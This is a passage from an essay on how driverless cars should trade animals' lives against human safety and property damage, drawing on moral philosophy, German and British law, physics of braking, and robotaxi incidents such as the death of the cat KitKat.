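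Treating a person and a dog equally would also be an odd policy. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car that ignores victims' characteristics still needs a rule for deciding which one to hit, such as choosing at random or staying on course. In their study of dilemmas about age, gender and status, participants found staying on course the most attractive. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) also offers an equal-treatment option, in a choice between passengers and pedestrians. If a car applied impartiality and staying on course to species, it would run over a child in its lane rather than swerve and hit a dog, an outcome that hardly anyone who wants equal treatment for men and women would want.

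The remaining objection is that a popular choice can be wrong. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that forces users to choose between black and white people. The results might show a racial bias, but nobody should conclude that the public wants racist cars. People who think species is as irrelevant as race can make the same objection to the preference for people over pets.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling raised a related objection to the virtual-reality study. He argued that snap judgements made under pressure don't determine what a car ought to do, and recommended turning to one of the best moral theories instead. In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) replied that the theories disagree, and that participants with four seconds to choose were surprisingly consistent. The researchers did not want cars to copy people without reflection, but they thought surveys could supply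 starting values for other rules to correct, and could draw attention to things that moral theories neglect, including the value of animals.

That seems a reasonable role for surveys. They are good evidence that most people want a car to save the person when either a person or a pet must die, and a rule that did the opposite would face strong resistance. But nearly every serious view of animals supports that choice in ordinary cases. The disagreement is about small risks to people, animals that nobody owns, and damage to property, and the surveys provide little or no evidence on these.

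### Four views of what an animal is worth

One view is that people always come first. A traditional argument for it is that only people can reason about right and wrong and hold each other responsible. Immanuel Kant concluded that people owe duties only to each other, and should be kind to animals because cruelty to them makes people crueller to one another. The usual objection is that babies and some adults with severe brain damage can't reason this way either, yet almost nobody thinks their safety comes second.

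Defenders can reply that belonging to the human community is what matters, much as parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger's. This explains why babies count. But parents still may not do whatever they like to other children for a small benefit to their own. Similarly, loyalty to other humans is a reason to give people more weight, but by itself it doesn't show that even the smallest human interest outweighs every animal interest.

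The practical argument is stronger. A public rule that puts every human above every animal is simple, protects people whom others might undervalue, and gives engineers no reason to rank people against each other. It also lets people in the oncoming lane trust that a car won't endanger them to save somebody's pet.

**Animals count as their owners' property.** On this view, the harm in running over a dog is the owner's loss. Insurers and courts already handle much of the damage this way, and designers can use a figure such as what owners would pay to protect a pet. But any price based on what owners would pay makes a stray worthless. This view also treats animals of the same species very differently. A champion racing pigeon can sell for more than most cars, while a street pigeon would count for nothing.

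Laws against cruelty are also hard to explain on this view. If a dog's suffering mattered only because it affected the owner, an owner who didn't care would be free to torture the dog. Few people accept that, so its own interests must count for something.

Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation*, has long defended the principle that similar interests count equally, whatever the species. The argument is that if a pain is bad for a person because of how it feels, the same pain is bad for a dog, and that species makes no more difference to this than race or sex does. Singer and Yip Fai Tse have applied the principle to AI. They say AI ethics should cover the animals AI affects, including those on the road.

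Singer's principle would let a car give a person's life much more weight than a dog's, as long as the reason was what each would lose. Singer allows that death can be a greater loss to a being that has plans and hopes for the future. The same reasoning could also give some people's lives more weight than others', though, and official rules forbid a car from weighing people by personal characteristics. A designer who adopted Singer's principle for animals would need a separate rule that all human lives count equally.

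This view also makes the dog case look incomplete, because the table gives only the probability that the dog dies. A dog that survives with a crushed pelvis may suffer for days. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* tests whether people judge torturing an animal to be worse than killing it, and the reverse for humans. If they do, a rule that counts only animal deaths leaves out the suffering that many people care about most.

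**Weight rises with awareness.** I. J. Good raised this option when discussing how much weight a machine should give to animals. If a typical person's awareness is 1 and an animal's is *a*, the machine multiplies the animal's interests by *a*. Unlike on Singer's view, the same pain would count for less in a less aware animal. This fits a common feeling that a chimpanzee matters more than a frog and a frog more than a fly, without requiring a sharp line between beings that count and beings that don't.

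Weighting animals by their awareness is difficult in practice. Scientists can study brains and behaviour, but they have no agreed scale of awareness, so a designer could choose almost any figure for a pigeon. This approach also needs a special rule for people, or a sleeping passenger might count for less than one who is awake.

### What Bendel thinks machines owe animals

Oliver Bendel combines several of these positions. Like Singer, Bendel starts from the fact that animals can suffer. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, quote Bendel's description of animals that machines leave "disturbed, irritated and scared" as well as injured or killed. A car can therefore harm an animal by frightening it, even without touching it.

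Unlike Singer, Bendel would protect animals only as far as people's safety permits. For example, cars can slow down for hedgehogs and toads if traffic allows. Bendel also considers grading animals by size, appearance or species much less problematic than grading people, especially when there are rational grounds for protecting a species. But grading by appearance is hard to defend if suffering is what matters.

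Bendel argues that moral machines can be built without a moral code that the whole world accepts. At home and in the garden, the residents' morality is often enough, as when they choose between LADYBIRD models, although the animal has no say in that choice.

### A dog, a deer, a pigeon and a stray cat

Suppose each of these animals takes the dog's place 12 metres ahead of the car and, as before, dies with probability 0.6 if the car brakes. For simplicity, the car can only brake or hit the parked car. With a human life valued at $14 million, hitting the parked car costs less than braking if the animal's life is valued at more than about $14,400, roughly a thousandth as much as a person's.

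| View | Pet dog | Deer | Pigeon | Stray cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People always first | Brake | Take whichever option is safer for people | Brake | Brake |
| Owner's property | Steer if the owner's loss exceeds $14,400 | Brake, unless hitting the deer costs more | Brake, unless it is a valuable racing pigeon | Brake |
| Like interests count alike | Steer if death costs the dog at least a thousandth of what it costs a person | Same test, plus the danger to people | Same test | Same test |
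| Weight rises with awareness | Steer if its weight is above a thousandth | Same test, plus the danger to people | Same test, which it is likelier to fail | Same test |

The deer is a special case because it is heavy enough to injure the people in the car. Even someone who gives deer no moral weight has a reason to avoid hitting one, and has to compare the danger of hitting it with the danger of steering into the parked car.

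A stray cat shows most clearly how the property view differs from the last two. If a car only brakes for a stray but steers around an identical pet, the different treatment protects the owner's feelings or money. That can be a legitimate aim, since a pet's death hurts a person as well as the animal, but it doesn't justify giving the stray no weight.

A thousandth of a person is a low threshold. Many people who say that humans matter far more than animals would probably still count a dog as more than that, so on these figures they should want the car to hit the parked car instead of the dog. If the cost of the damage didn't matter, the threshold would fall to the 15 millionths of a person that Gips's formula gave, which even a pigeon might exceed.

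### A dog's death against a bruise

Giving humans priority over animals is most plausible when a human life is at stake. Sütfeld raised a harder case with The Christian Science Monitor, asking whether a car should be forbidden to avoid a dog if there is "an ever so little chance of mild injury to a human".

Suppose steering onto a grass verge would save the dog but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance that a passenger bruises a wrist. If the car brakes in its lane instead, nobody is hurt, but the dog has a 95% chance of dying. A strict ranking that includes minor injuries requires the car to brake. If cars faced this choice 100,000 times, following the ranking would prevent about 100 bruised wrists, and about 95,000 dogs would die.

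Hardly anyone lives by such a ranking. Driving a sick dog to the vet exposes passengers, pedestrians and other drivers to a small risk of injuries much worse than a bruise, purely for the dog's sake, and few people think this is wrong. A defender of the ranking might answer that society has already accepted the ordinary risks of driving, while a swerve adds a new one. But society accepted those risks because the benefits seemed worth it, and those benefits include getting animals to the vet.

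The defender can adopt a narrower rule that gives priority only to human life and serious injury, which Germany's Road Traffic Act seems to allow. This helps, but not enough, because any manoeuvre that might bruise a wrist also has a much smaller chance of killing somebody, perhaps 1 in 10 million. If every difference in the risk of death counts, the car must still brake.

To avoid this result, a human-priority rule needs some tolerance for risk to people, as well as a limit on which injuries count. The rule can still put people first in an important sense, because no number of animals would justify a risk above that tolerance. The size of the tolerance should probably depend on who bears the risk. Bendel's point about the household suggests that passengers could agree to risk a bruise for a dog's sake, but they can't agree to that risk on behalf of a cyclist.

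Sütfeld's own example, with a 5% risk of injury, is more difficult. Over 100,000 cases, 5,000 people would be injured. If the injuries were bruises, saving nearly 100,000 dogs might still be worth it, but if they included broken backs, most people would want the car to brake. Injuries vary too much in severity for a rule to give them all the same rank.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, told The Christian Science Monitor that such dilemmas have no right answer and that society needs to agree on an acceptable balance of risks. Easy cases may have a right answer, however. Letting a dog die to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bruise is a mistake on every view here except the strictest form of human priority and, if nobody values the dog, the property view. Agreement is more necessary when the possible injuries are serious and their chances are small but not tiny.

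### Between persons and things

The law has not settled on one of these views. Since 1990, section 90a of Germany's Civil Code has stated that animals are not things, but it applies the rules for things to them, with the necessary changes, unless another law provides otherwise. An owner can still sell a dog, and a person who wrongfully injures it owes the owner compensation.

When repairing an object would cost far more than it is worth, German law generally allows the person responsible to pay its value instead. But under section 251, the cost of treating an injured animal isn't disproportionate merely because it greatly exceeds the animal's value. A court can therefore award more for treating a mongrel than anyone would pay to buy it. The court must still judge when the cost is too high, and the claim still belongs to the owner.

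Germany's Animal Welfare Act protects animals directly, including from their owners, by forbidding anyone to cause them pain, suffering or harm without good reason. Protecting people would normally be a good reason for a car to hit a dog. Avoiding $50 of scratches from a soft hedge looks like a poor one, though lawmakers did not write the Act with driverless cars in mind.

British traffic law distinguishes between animals by species. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver involved in an accident that injures certain animals must stop and give their details to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking, or report the accident to the police. The law covers horses, cattle, asses, mules, sheep, pigs, goats and dogs, so it includes only the dog among the four animals above.

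The list has more to do with farming and ownership than with suffering. It leaves out cats and deer, though a cat can presumably suffer about as much as a dog, and a deer about as much as a goat. It doesn't follow ownership exactly, since it includes stray dogs but not pet cats. The duty begins only after the accident, and doesn't require the driver to accept any particular risk or loss to avoid hitting the animal.

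## What driverless cars do about animals

The dog case assumes that the car has already recognised a dog and only has to decide what to hit. In real collisions between driverless cars and animals, it is often unclear whether the car detected the animal. Some of these collisions barely involved a trade-off.

### What has to work before a rule applies

A rule about animals can change what a car does only if the software detects an animal, classifies it as one, predicts where it will go, and keeps track of it if it passes out of sight.

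Small animals are hard to detect in time. At 50 km/h, the car in the dog case needs about 16 metres to stop. A kitten 15 cm tall at that distance takes up about half a degree of the car's view. If a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has beams a tenth of a degree apart, about five rows of them hit the kitten. At 40 metres, only two rows do. Cameras usually see finer detail, but they need contrast:

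C = (L_animal − L_road) ÷ L_road

where L is brightness. For a grey kitten on grey tarmac, C is close to zero, and at night the random noise in the image can be larger than the difference. Lidar supplies its own light, so it doesn't depend on this contrast, but a few laser points could be a kitten or a paper bag.

Classifying objects can involve a trade-off between the safety of animals and people. If the software gives a 10% chance that a grey patch is a cat, someone has to decide whether that is high enough for the car to brake. A low threshold spares more cats but causes more needless braking, which can endanger people in the car behind. The threshold affects how many animals die, though engineers may regard it as a technical setting.

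Animals are also hard to predict. Scott Moura, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, that a car has to predict how an animal will react to the car's movements. The animal may not react if it can't hear the car. Tran and colleagues note that quiet electric vehicles are a problem for species that rely on sound.

When something hides an animal from a driverless car, tracking software can keep an estimate of where the animal is, but designers have to choose how long to keep it. If the software drops the estimate too soon, the car may drive over a cat that is still there. If the software never drops it, the car could wait indefinitely for a cat that has left on the other side.

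### KitKat

KitKat was a tabby cat who lived at Randa's Market in San Francisco's Mission District, where neighbours called him the Mayor of 16th Street. Shortly before midnight on October 27, 2025, a Waymo taxi that had stopped outside to pick up passengers drove over the back half of his body, and he died soon afterwards.

Waymo confirmed the collision three days later and said a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But two witnesses told Mission Local that the cat, KitKat, had been sitting in front of the car for five to eight seconds before he went underneath.

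The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes security footage that the shop's owner released in December. KitKat walked under the front of the waiting taxi, and a bystander, Meg Brigman, crouched and tried to lure him out, but he retreated towards the back of the car. Brigman moved away, and the taxi drove off within seconds. By Mission Local's count, KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds.

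The footage supports the witnesses. Waymo's statement might be accurate about the cat's last movement, since he was retreating as the car left, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the car had no time to react. Waymo later said it hadn't mentioned Brigman, the bystander, to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. That is a considerate reason, but it doesn't explain why the statement also left out the 25 seconds.

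The car had almost certainly detected KitKat in front of it, but it could not track him once he was underneath, where Waymo confirmed that its cars have no sensors. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the car lacked "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She added that autonomous vehicles have no memory. That is too sweeping a claim about tracking software in general, but whatever memory this car had did not keep it from driving off. Waymo did not let Mission Local see the car's video, which might have settled what the software registered.

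The car also missed a clue that most people would have understood. According to Waymo, it pulled away once the pedestrian was out of its path, so it presumably treated Brigman only as an obstacle. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars can interpret a police officer's hand signals but that this one probably couldn't recognise that someone looking under it might signal a problem. Brigman had no quick way to alert the car either, as the official way for people outside it to report a problem was to scan a QR code that leads to contact details.

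A human driver can't see under a car and might have missed a cat at the kerb, but would probably have noticed a woman kneeling by the front wheel and asked what was wrong.

There was hardly any trade-off. Waiting at the kerb would have endangered nobody, and a 30-second wait costs 17 cents if a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. At $10,000 for a cat, the value used for the dog in the earlier calculation, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of killing the cat by more than 17 in a million. Even someone who values a cat at $100 should have wanted the car to wait. But an explicit rule ranking animals above small delays would not have saved KitKat, because the software had not identified a cat to apply it to.

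Brigman and KitKat's owner both want companies to put sensors under their cars, but experts told Mission Local that such sensors would quickly get too dirty to work. Better tracking of whatever goes under a car would protect people as well as animals. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, did not detect a woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet.

### A dog in San Francisco

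On the evening of November 30, 2025, about five weeks after KitKat's death, another Waymo hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco's Western Addition. A passenger estimated that the dog weighed 20 to 30 pounds, Mission Local reported. It had severe pelvic injuries, and its owners decided to have it put down. According to KQED's *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat*, Waymo reportedly offered to help with the veterinary bills and pay for the owners to adopt a new pet.

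A crash report filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, appears to describe the same collision. It gives a speed of 20 mph (32 km/h) and places the dog in the car's lane, where the front right of the car hit it. The automated system was driving. The report's severity category is "Property Damage. No Injured Reported", since the form has no category for an injured dog.

By the braking figures from the dog case, a car travelling at 32 km/h can stop in just under 8 metres. If the dog was visible from further away, the car probably failed to detect it, classify it or predict its path. If the dog ran out from between parked cars 5 metres ahead, the car could not have stopped in time even if all three steps worked. In its public statement, Waymo said only that the vehicle had "made contact" with the dog, and did not give the distance or say whether the car braked.

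This incident is the closest to the dog case. The car may have had a choice between braking and steering, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or which its software would have selected. There is similar doubt about an earlier collision, in May 2023, when a Waymo killed a small dog. The company called the crash "unavoidable" in its filing with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to *The Death of KitKat*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes. That could mean that no manoeuvre would have saved the dog, or only that braking would not have.

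### A duck in Austin

The next well-known case happened on March 31, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Ducks*. A car from Avride, which tests self-driving vehicles in Austin, Texas, killed a duck nesting near Mueller Lake Park. The car was in autonomous mode, with a safety operator on board to take over if something went wrong.

Lewis Pierce, a resident who saw the collision, said the car did not slow down before hitting the duck or stop afterwards, and that the person in the driver's seat had their hands off the wheel. Pierce also said the car had run a stop sign moments earlier. Landymore (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, reports that Avride denied this, citing vehicle data that showed complete stops at all the relevant signs. The company confirmed that it was investigating a wildlife collision.

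If Pierce is right that the car never slowed down, there are at least three possible explanations. The software may not have detected the duck, or may have classified it as harmless debris. Or it may have recognised a bird and carried on, either because it predicted that the duck would fly away or because its designers didn't want it to brake for birds. Only a decision not to brake for birds would be a deliberate trade-off, and Avride's public statements don't show which explanation is correct. The operator on board did not prevent the collision either.

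Audacy reported that Avride temporarily excluded the roads around the lake from testing and gave its safety staff additional guidance. Excluding the roads was a trade-off, since the company gave up some test driving to protect every duck there from its test cars, whether or not the software could detect it. The rule is also unusually explicit, because anyone can check whether the company follows it by watching the road.

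By early May, NHTSA was investigating Avride over 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The OECD's *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026) summarises the harm as property damage and one minor injury, and doesn't mention the duck.

### Tesla and the grey kittens

On October 3, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. According to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Musk said they would not run even later because Tesla was working mainly on not hitting pets that its cars struggle to spot after sunset, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac".

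The problem is detecting the animal, and Tesla's robotaxis are especially vulnerable to it because they rely on cameras. Musk has long dismissed lidar and says that cameras can see very well in the dark with the right software. Waymo's latest system combines 13 cameras with four lidars and six radars. That should help it detect a grey kitten on the road ahead, but none of those sensors can detect a cat under the car.

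If Musk's explanation is correct, Tesla is giving up fares to save pets by closing early. Suppose an extra hour would earn Tesla $2,000 a night and kill one pet every ten nights (both figures are invented). Staying closed would then cost $20,000 for each pet saved, twice what Carlson and colleagues recommended for a dog. But Tesla may also be closing early because its cameras work poorly in the dark, which would be a less flattering reason. NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility, and a camera system that misses a kitten could also miss a person in dark clothes lying in the road.

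Later that month, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" in a livestreamed interview. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reported the remark on October 12, along with Musk's promise of a Tesla update for detecting animals at night. Musk said that Tesla had solved the problem, but gave no data or release date for the update. The Daily Mail's account, republished in Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), includes no reply from Waymo, and the company does not seem to have answered publicly. A year earlier, after KitKat's death, Musk had reposted a message that defended driverless cars as saviours of neighbourhood pets, Gizmodo reported.

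### What the companies have published

Waymo, Tesla and Avride do not appear to have published any rule for how their cars treat animals of different sizes. Tesla has shown a car waiting for chickens, and Waymo says its cars have no blind spots, but neither is a policy on animals. A cat's owner can't find out whether a car that recognises a cat will brake hard, slow gently or keep going.

Cummings wants Waymo to disclose whether it has trained its vision system adequately on cats, dogs and small children, by day and by night. That would help people judge how well the system detects and classifies them. To judge how the car trades off animals against people and property, they would also need to know what confidence level the software requires before the car brakes, and whether the car ever leaves its lane to avoid an animal. Companies may worry that publishing such rules would invite lawsuits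 or pranks, but they could list the smallest animals their cars can reliably detect at various speeds without revealing much.

Outside researchers have not filled the gap. Tran and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on animals and autonomous machines and found that only nine were empirical studies of how the two interact. The examples they give of those nine concern drones, delivery robots, guide dogs and lawnmowers, not cars hitting animals. (They left out papers that dealt only with detection technology.)

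### Advice to human drivers

Road-safety agencies commonly tell drivers to brake firmly and stay in their lane if a deer runs out, and not to swerve. Part of the reason is that a tyre has limited grip, which braking and steering have to share:

b² + s² ≤ g²

where b is the braking, s is the sideways acceleration and g is the most the tyres can manage, or 8 m/s² on the road in the dog case. A driver who brakes as hard as possible has no grip left for steering, while one who uses all the grip to swerve isn't slowing down.

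Braking also makes a collision less severe even when it doesn't prevent one. In the dog case, braking slows the car from 50 to 30 km/h before the impact, which removes about two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy. If the car swerves instead and hits something else, it hits it at nearly full speed.

A swerve also helps only over a limited range of distances. To miss a dog 30 cm wide in the middle of the lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has to move about 1.05 metres sideways. At 8 m/s² that takes about half a second. Assuming that a human driver takes one second to react and a driverless car 0.3 seconds, the distances are:

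| Driver and speed | Closest dog a swerve can miss | Closest dog the car can stop for |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 50 km/h | 21 m | 26 m |
| Human, 100 km/h | 42 m | 76 m |
| Driverless car, 50 km/h | 11 m | 16 m |

For a human driver in town, swerving would save a dog that braking would hit only if the dog is between 21 and 26 metres away. At 100 km/h the range is much wider, but the danger of losing control is also much greater. Even at 50 km/h, a car that has just cleared the dog is moving sideways at about 4 metres per second. By the time it straightens out, it has moved more than 2 metres sideways, so most of it is in the next lane. These figures assume that the tyres grip perfectly and the dog stands still. The dog in the dog case is 12 metres away, which is barely far enough for a swerve to miss it.

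Crash evidence also suggests that swerving to avoid an animal can be more dangerous than hitting it. Most collisions with deer damage the car without killing anyone inside, whereas hitting a tree or an oncoming vehicle is much more likely to be fatal. However, the danger of swerving can't be measured exactly from crash records, because a driver who swerves round a dog and hits a tree may be recorded only as hitting a tree, and one who swerves safely usually isn't recorded at all.

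The advice has exceptions. Drivers in moose country are sometimes told to steer behind the animal if they can't stop, because a moose is tall enough for its body to come through the windscreen. Drivers elsewhere may be told not to brake sharply when another vehicle is close behind. Both exceptions are meant to protect people, as is the advice to stay in lane. That advice isn't based on a view of what a deer is worth, though it fits the official rankings that put people first.

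The advice to brake in lane suits human drivers better than driverless cars. A startled driver has no time to check the next lane, so a simple rule is safer than a quick judgement. A car with sensors on every side may already have detected that the lane is empty, and braking in lane would then kill the animal for little or no gain in human safety. But its makers would need good evidence that this detection is reliable, because wrongly classifying the lane as empty once in 5,000 times is enough to produce the risk in the dog case.

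### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, according to The New York Times. Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals across the United States between July 2025 and July 2026, including six that it said involved domestic animals. Tesla reported one, with a human supervisor in the car. These federal figures, from the article that Ghanamma republished, give some support to Musk's charge that Waymo's cars hit pets, but they don't show that Tesla's cars are better at avoiding them.

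Tesla runs a smaller fleet, mostly in Austin, and closes its service before the late-night hours, when pets are hardest to see. KitKat was killed at about 11:40 p.m., after Tesla's service would have closed under its new Austin hours. The counts are also too small to give precise rates. If only chance varied the number from year to year, nine crashes in a year would be consistent with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 a year, and one crash with an average of almost zero to between 5 and 6.

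Comparing either company with human drivers is even harder, because nobody knows how many animals human drivers hit. Mission Local puts the national figure at probably more than 1 million a year, while Bendel cited an estimate of 1 million killed every day. The message that Musk reposted claimed 5.4 million a year for cats alone. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a million animals a year would be one every 3.2 million miles, and a million a day would be one about every 9,000 miles.

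If Waymo's cars drove 100 million miles in the year of the nine crashes, they had one crash for every 11 million miles. That would make them three to four times as safe for animals as human drivers on the lower estimate, and more than 1,000 times as safe on the higher one. Neither result means much, because the higher estimate, of a million a day, presumably includes many small wild animals on country roads, where robotaxis rarely go, and a car with no sensors underneath may run over a squirrel without detecting anything to report.

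Waymo's general safety record doesn't settle the question either. In September 2026 the company said that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). A car that is much better at avoiding people may well be better at avoiding large dogs, which are about as big as a small child, but this is less likely for cats at the kerb. Changing Lanes argues that automated vehicles do very well at highway speeds but falter in "the final two feet", close to the kerb, which is where KitKat died.

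A fair comparison would count collisions with animals in the same way for human drivers and driverless cars, on the same streets and at the same hours. Researchers could fit cameras to a sample of human-driven taxis in San Francisco and have the same people review the taxis' footage and Waymo's. Reviewers could also record near misses, which are more common than collisions and would show sooner whether the cars detect small animals.

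## How much of everyday moral judgement can be written as rules

No driving manual covers a woman kneeling beside a stopped taxi to coax out a cat, but most drivers would know to wait for her. People make judgements like this all day without consulting a rule. Philosophers disagree about codifiability, the extent to which right judgement can be written as rules that need no further judgement to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), moral generalists think principles are the best way to understand morality, and moral particularists deny this.

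The dispute tends to run together three claims:

- Right answers follow from a finite number of principles.
- People could state those principles.
- A machine could apply the stated principles without any further judgement.

An argument against one of these claims may not refute the others. Moral principles could exist even if nobody can state them, much as English had a grammar before anybody wrote a grammar book. People can easily state the rule "be fair", but a machine that can't recognise fairness can't apply it. A machine can also apply a stated rule perfectly, and usually get the right answer, even if no finite set of rules covers every case.

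A simple rule helps to show what each argument would prove: "Do not damage property to save an animal." Suppose that no person is in danger, so that only the property and the animal are at stake. The rule works well enough if a car would have to wreck a shop front to miss a wasp. It seems wrong in these cases:

- The animal is a guide dog, and a blind person relies on it.
- The animal is one of the last few dozen of its species.
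- The property is a rotten fence that is worth nothing.
- The owner of the property would gladly lose it to save the animal.

### The case against a moral code

Aristotle thought that ethics could not be exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites his warnings that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that judging a particular case depends on perception. On this view, the property rule is a rough generalisation, and a driver who notices the guide dog's harness can recognise an exception without a second rule. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle was a particularist. His remarks concern the generalisations that people can produce, and they do not rule out an exact principle that nobody has found.

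Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, listed several prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not injuring them, but held that no formula determines which takes priority when two conflict. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise to prevent a serious accident, but should keep it if breaking it would do only slightly more good. Ross thought that a person can only study the situation and form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing.

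The property rule resembles Ross's example that people should not in general steal from one person to give alms to another, because the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. But a car that runs over a dog injures it. If the duty not to injure covers animals, it counts against hitting the dog as well as against damaging property, and the blind owner of a guide dog has a further claim. Damaging the rotten fence is more like breaking the trivial promise. Ross's list includes all these considerations but gives no way to weigh them against each other.

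Ross answered that rival theories are no better off. A philosopher who wants people to produce as much good as possible must still compare, for instance, knowledge with pleasure, and can rely only on opinion to do it. That is a fair reply to another philosopher, but it doesn't help a programmer, who has to turn the opinion into a number or an ordering before the car leaves the factory.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, doubted that even a very long code would work. In McDowell's example, a kind person reliably sees what a situation requires. This sometimes means seeing that one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, so kindness also takes a sense of fairness. McDowell concluded that the virtues are all parts of one sensitivity. McDowell argued that however carefully someone wrote this sensitivity down as rules, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying them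 mechanically seemed wrong, even if the writer's views had not changed. McDowell also argued that nobody could rank people's concerns in advance for every predicament.

McDowell also rejected the idea that good judgement means weighing considerations against each other. Someone who skips a party to comfort a friend has noticed that the friend is in trouble, which is the fact that matters. In McDowell's view, a situation can silence a competing consideration, so that a virtuous person gives it no weight at all. A sensible driver who sees a guide dog in front of a rotten fence doesn't consider the price of the fence. An expected-cost rule would also favour the dog, but by weighing the fence's price against the dog's value, a calculation that McDowell thought a good person doesn't make.

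The deeper part of McDowell's case comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that this is the same thing as before. The pupil's earlier answers were all consistent with continuing this way. McDowell argued that people continue the series alike because they share a sense of what is similar to what, not because a rule operates mechanically in their heads. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we can't fault moral judgement for depending on it too.

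This argument removes one reason to expect morality to have a code, but it doesn't show that morality lacks one. Adding 2 does have a formula, and a pocket calculator applies it without sharing anyone's sense of what is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related worry that if the point holds wherever people use concepts, it shows nothing special about morality. McDowell otherwise relied on readers finding a complete moral code implausible. Many do, and they will think that Knuth's standard, which Gips quoted, is too strict in making an algorithm the test of understanding.

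Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejected Ross's assumption that each consideration always counts the same way, even when others outweigh it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a fact which is a reason for an action in one situation may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. Being considerate is usually good, but the fact that wiping a torturer's brow would be considerate is no reason to do it. Illegality usually counts against an action, but it may count in favour when someone is protesting against a bad law.

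Circumstances can also reverse the usual judgements about property and animals. Knocking down a fence normally counts against a manoeuvre, but it counts in favour if the owner was about to pay somebody to demolish the fence. Saving an animal is normally good, but it may be bad if the animal is a rat on an island where rare birds nest on the ground.

Variation of this kind doesn't by itself prevent morality from being written as rules, because the variation may follow rules. For example, "Knocking down a fence counts against a manoeuvre unless the owner wants it down" is a rule about when a reason changes direction. It may also be that some considerations vary while others always count the same way, a weak particularism that Garrett Cullity discusses in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Richard Holton holds that each moral truth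 has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Whether reasons change direction is therefore a separate question from whether a finite set of principles is enough.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general terms have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly apply to some cases but it is uncertain whether they apply to others. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans roller skates. Hart thought this happens because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined.

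The property rule leaves many cases unclear. It isn't obvious whether a snail counts as an animal, or a scuffed bumper as damage. Most dogs are somebody's property, so a car that hits a dog to spare a fence still damages property. A machine would need some further judgement to settle these cases. But Hart also thought that rules have plain cases, and the guide dog is one of them. It is clearly an animal and the parked car beside it is clearly property, so the wording isn't vague here, but the rule gives an answer that most people would reject.

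### Writing the exceptions in

The obvious repair is to add the exceptions to the rule. Brad Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, defends this approach. (This is not the Hooker who wrote with Kim.) A principle against harming others might become a principle against harming them except in the course of just punishment, protecting the innocent, respecting their informed wishes or competing fairly. The property rule can have exceptions too:

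| Case | A possible exception | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Guide dog | Unless a person depends on the animal | Whether a lonely pensioner depends on a pet |
| Rare species | Unless the species is on an official list | Very little, if the car can identify the species |
| Worthless fence | Unless the repair costs less than $50 | Whether the fence has a use that its price doesn't reflect |
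| Willing owner | Unless the owner has agreed | Whether a shout from the pavement counts, and whether it came from the owner |

The exception for rare species requires the least judgement from the robot, because officials have already decided which species to list. But the rule will be wrong about any rare species they forgot.

Dancy has two objections to repairing a principle by adding exceptions. First, the repairs have no obvious stopping point, since each exception invites a further counterexample. Second, the finished principle is no longer a reason. The owner's agreement, for example, only removes an objection to saving the dog and isn't what makes saving it good. On Dancy's account, a principle with every exception included guarantees that there is a good reason somewhere inside it, but people can recognise that reason without the guarantee.

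The point about guarantees has some force as philosophy, but a designer can ignore it because a guarantee is what a designer wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes principles that explain why actions are right from principles that help people choose them. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market consists of, but "hold a varied portfolio" is more useful to an investor. A rule for a car only has to guide the car well, whether or not it reflects the true structure of moral reasons.

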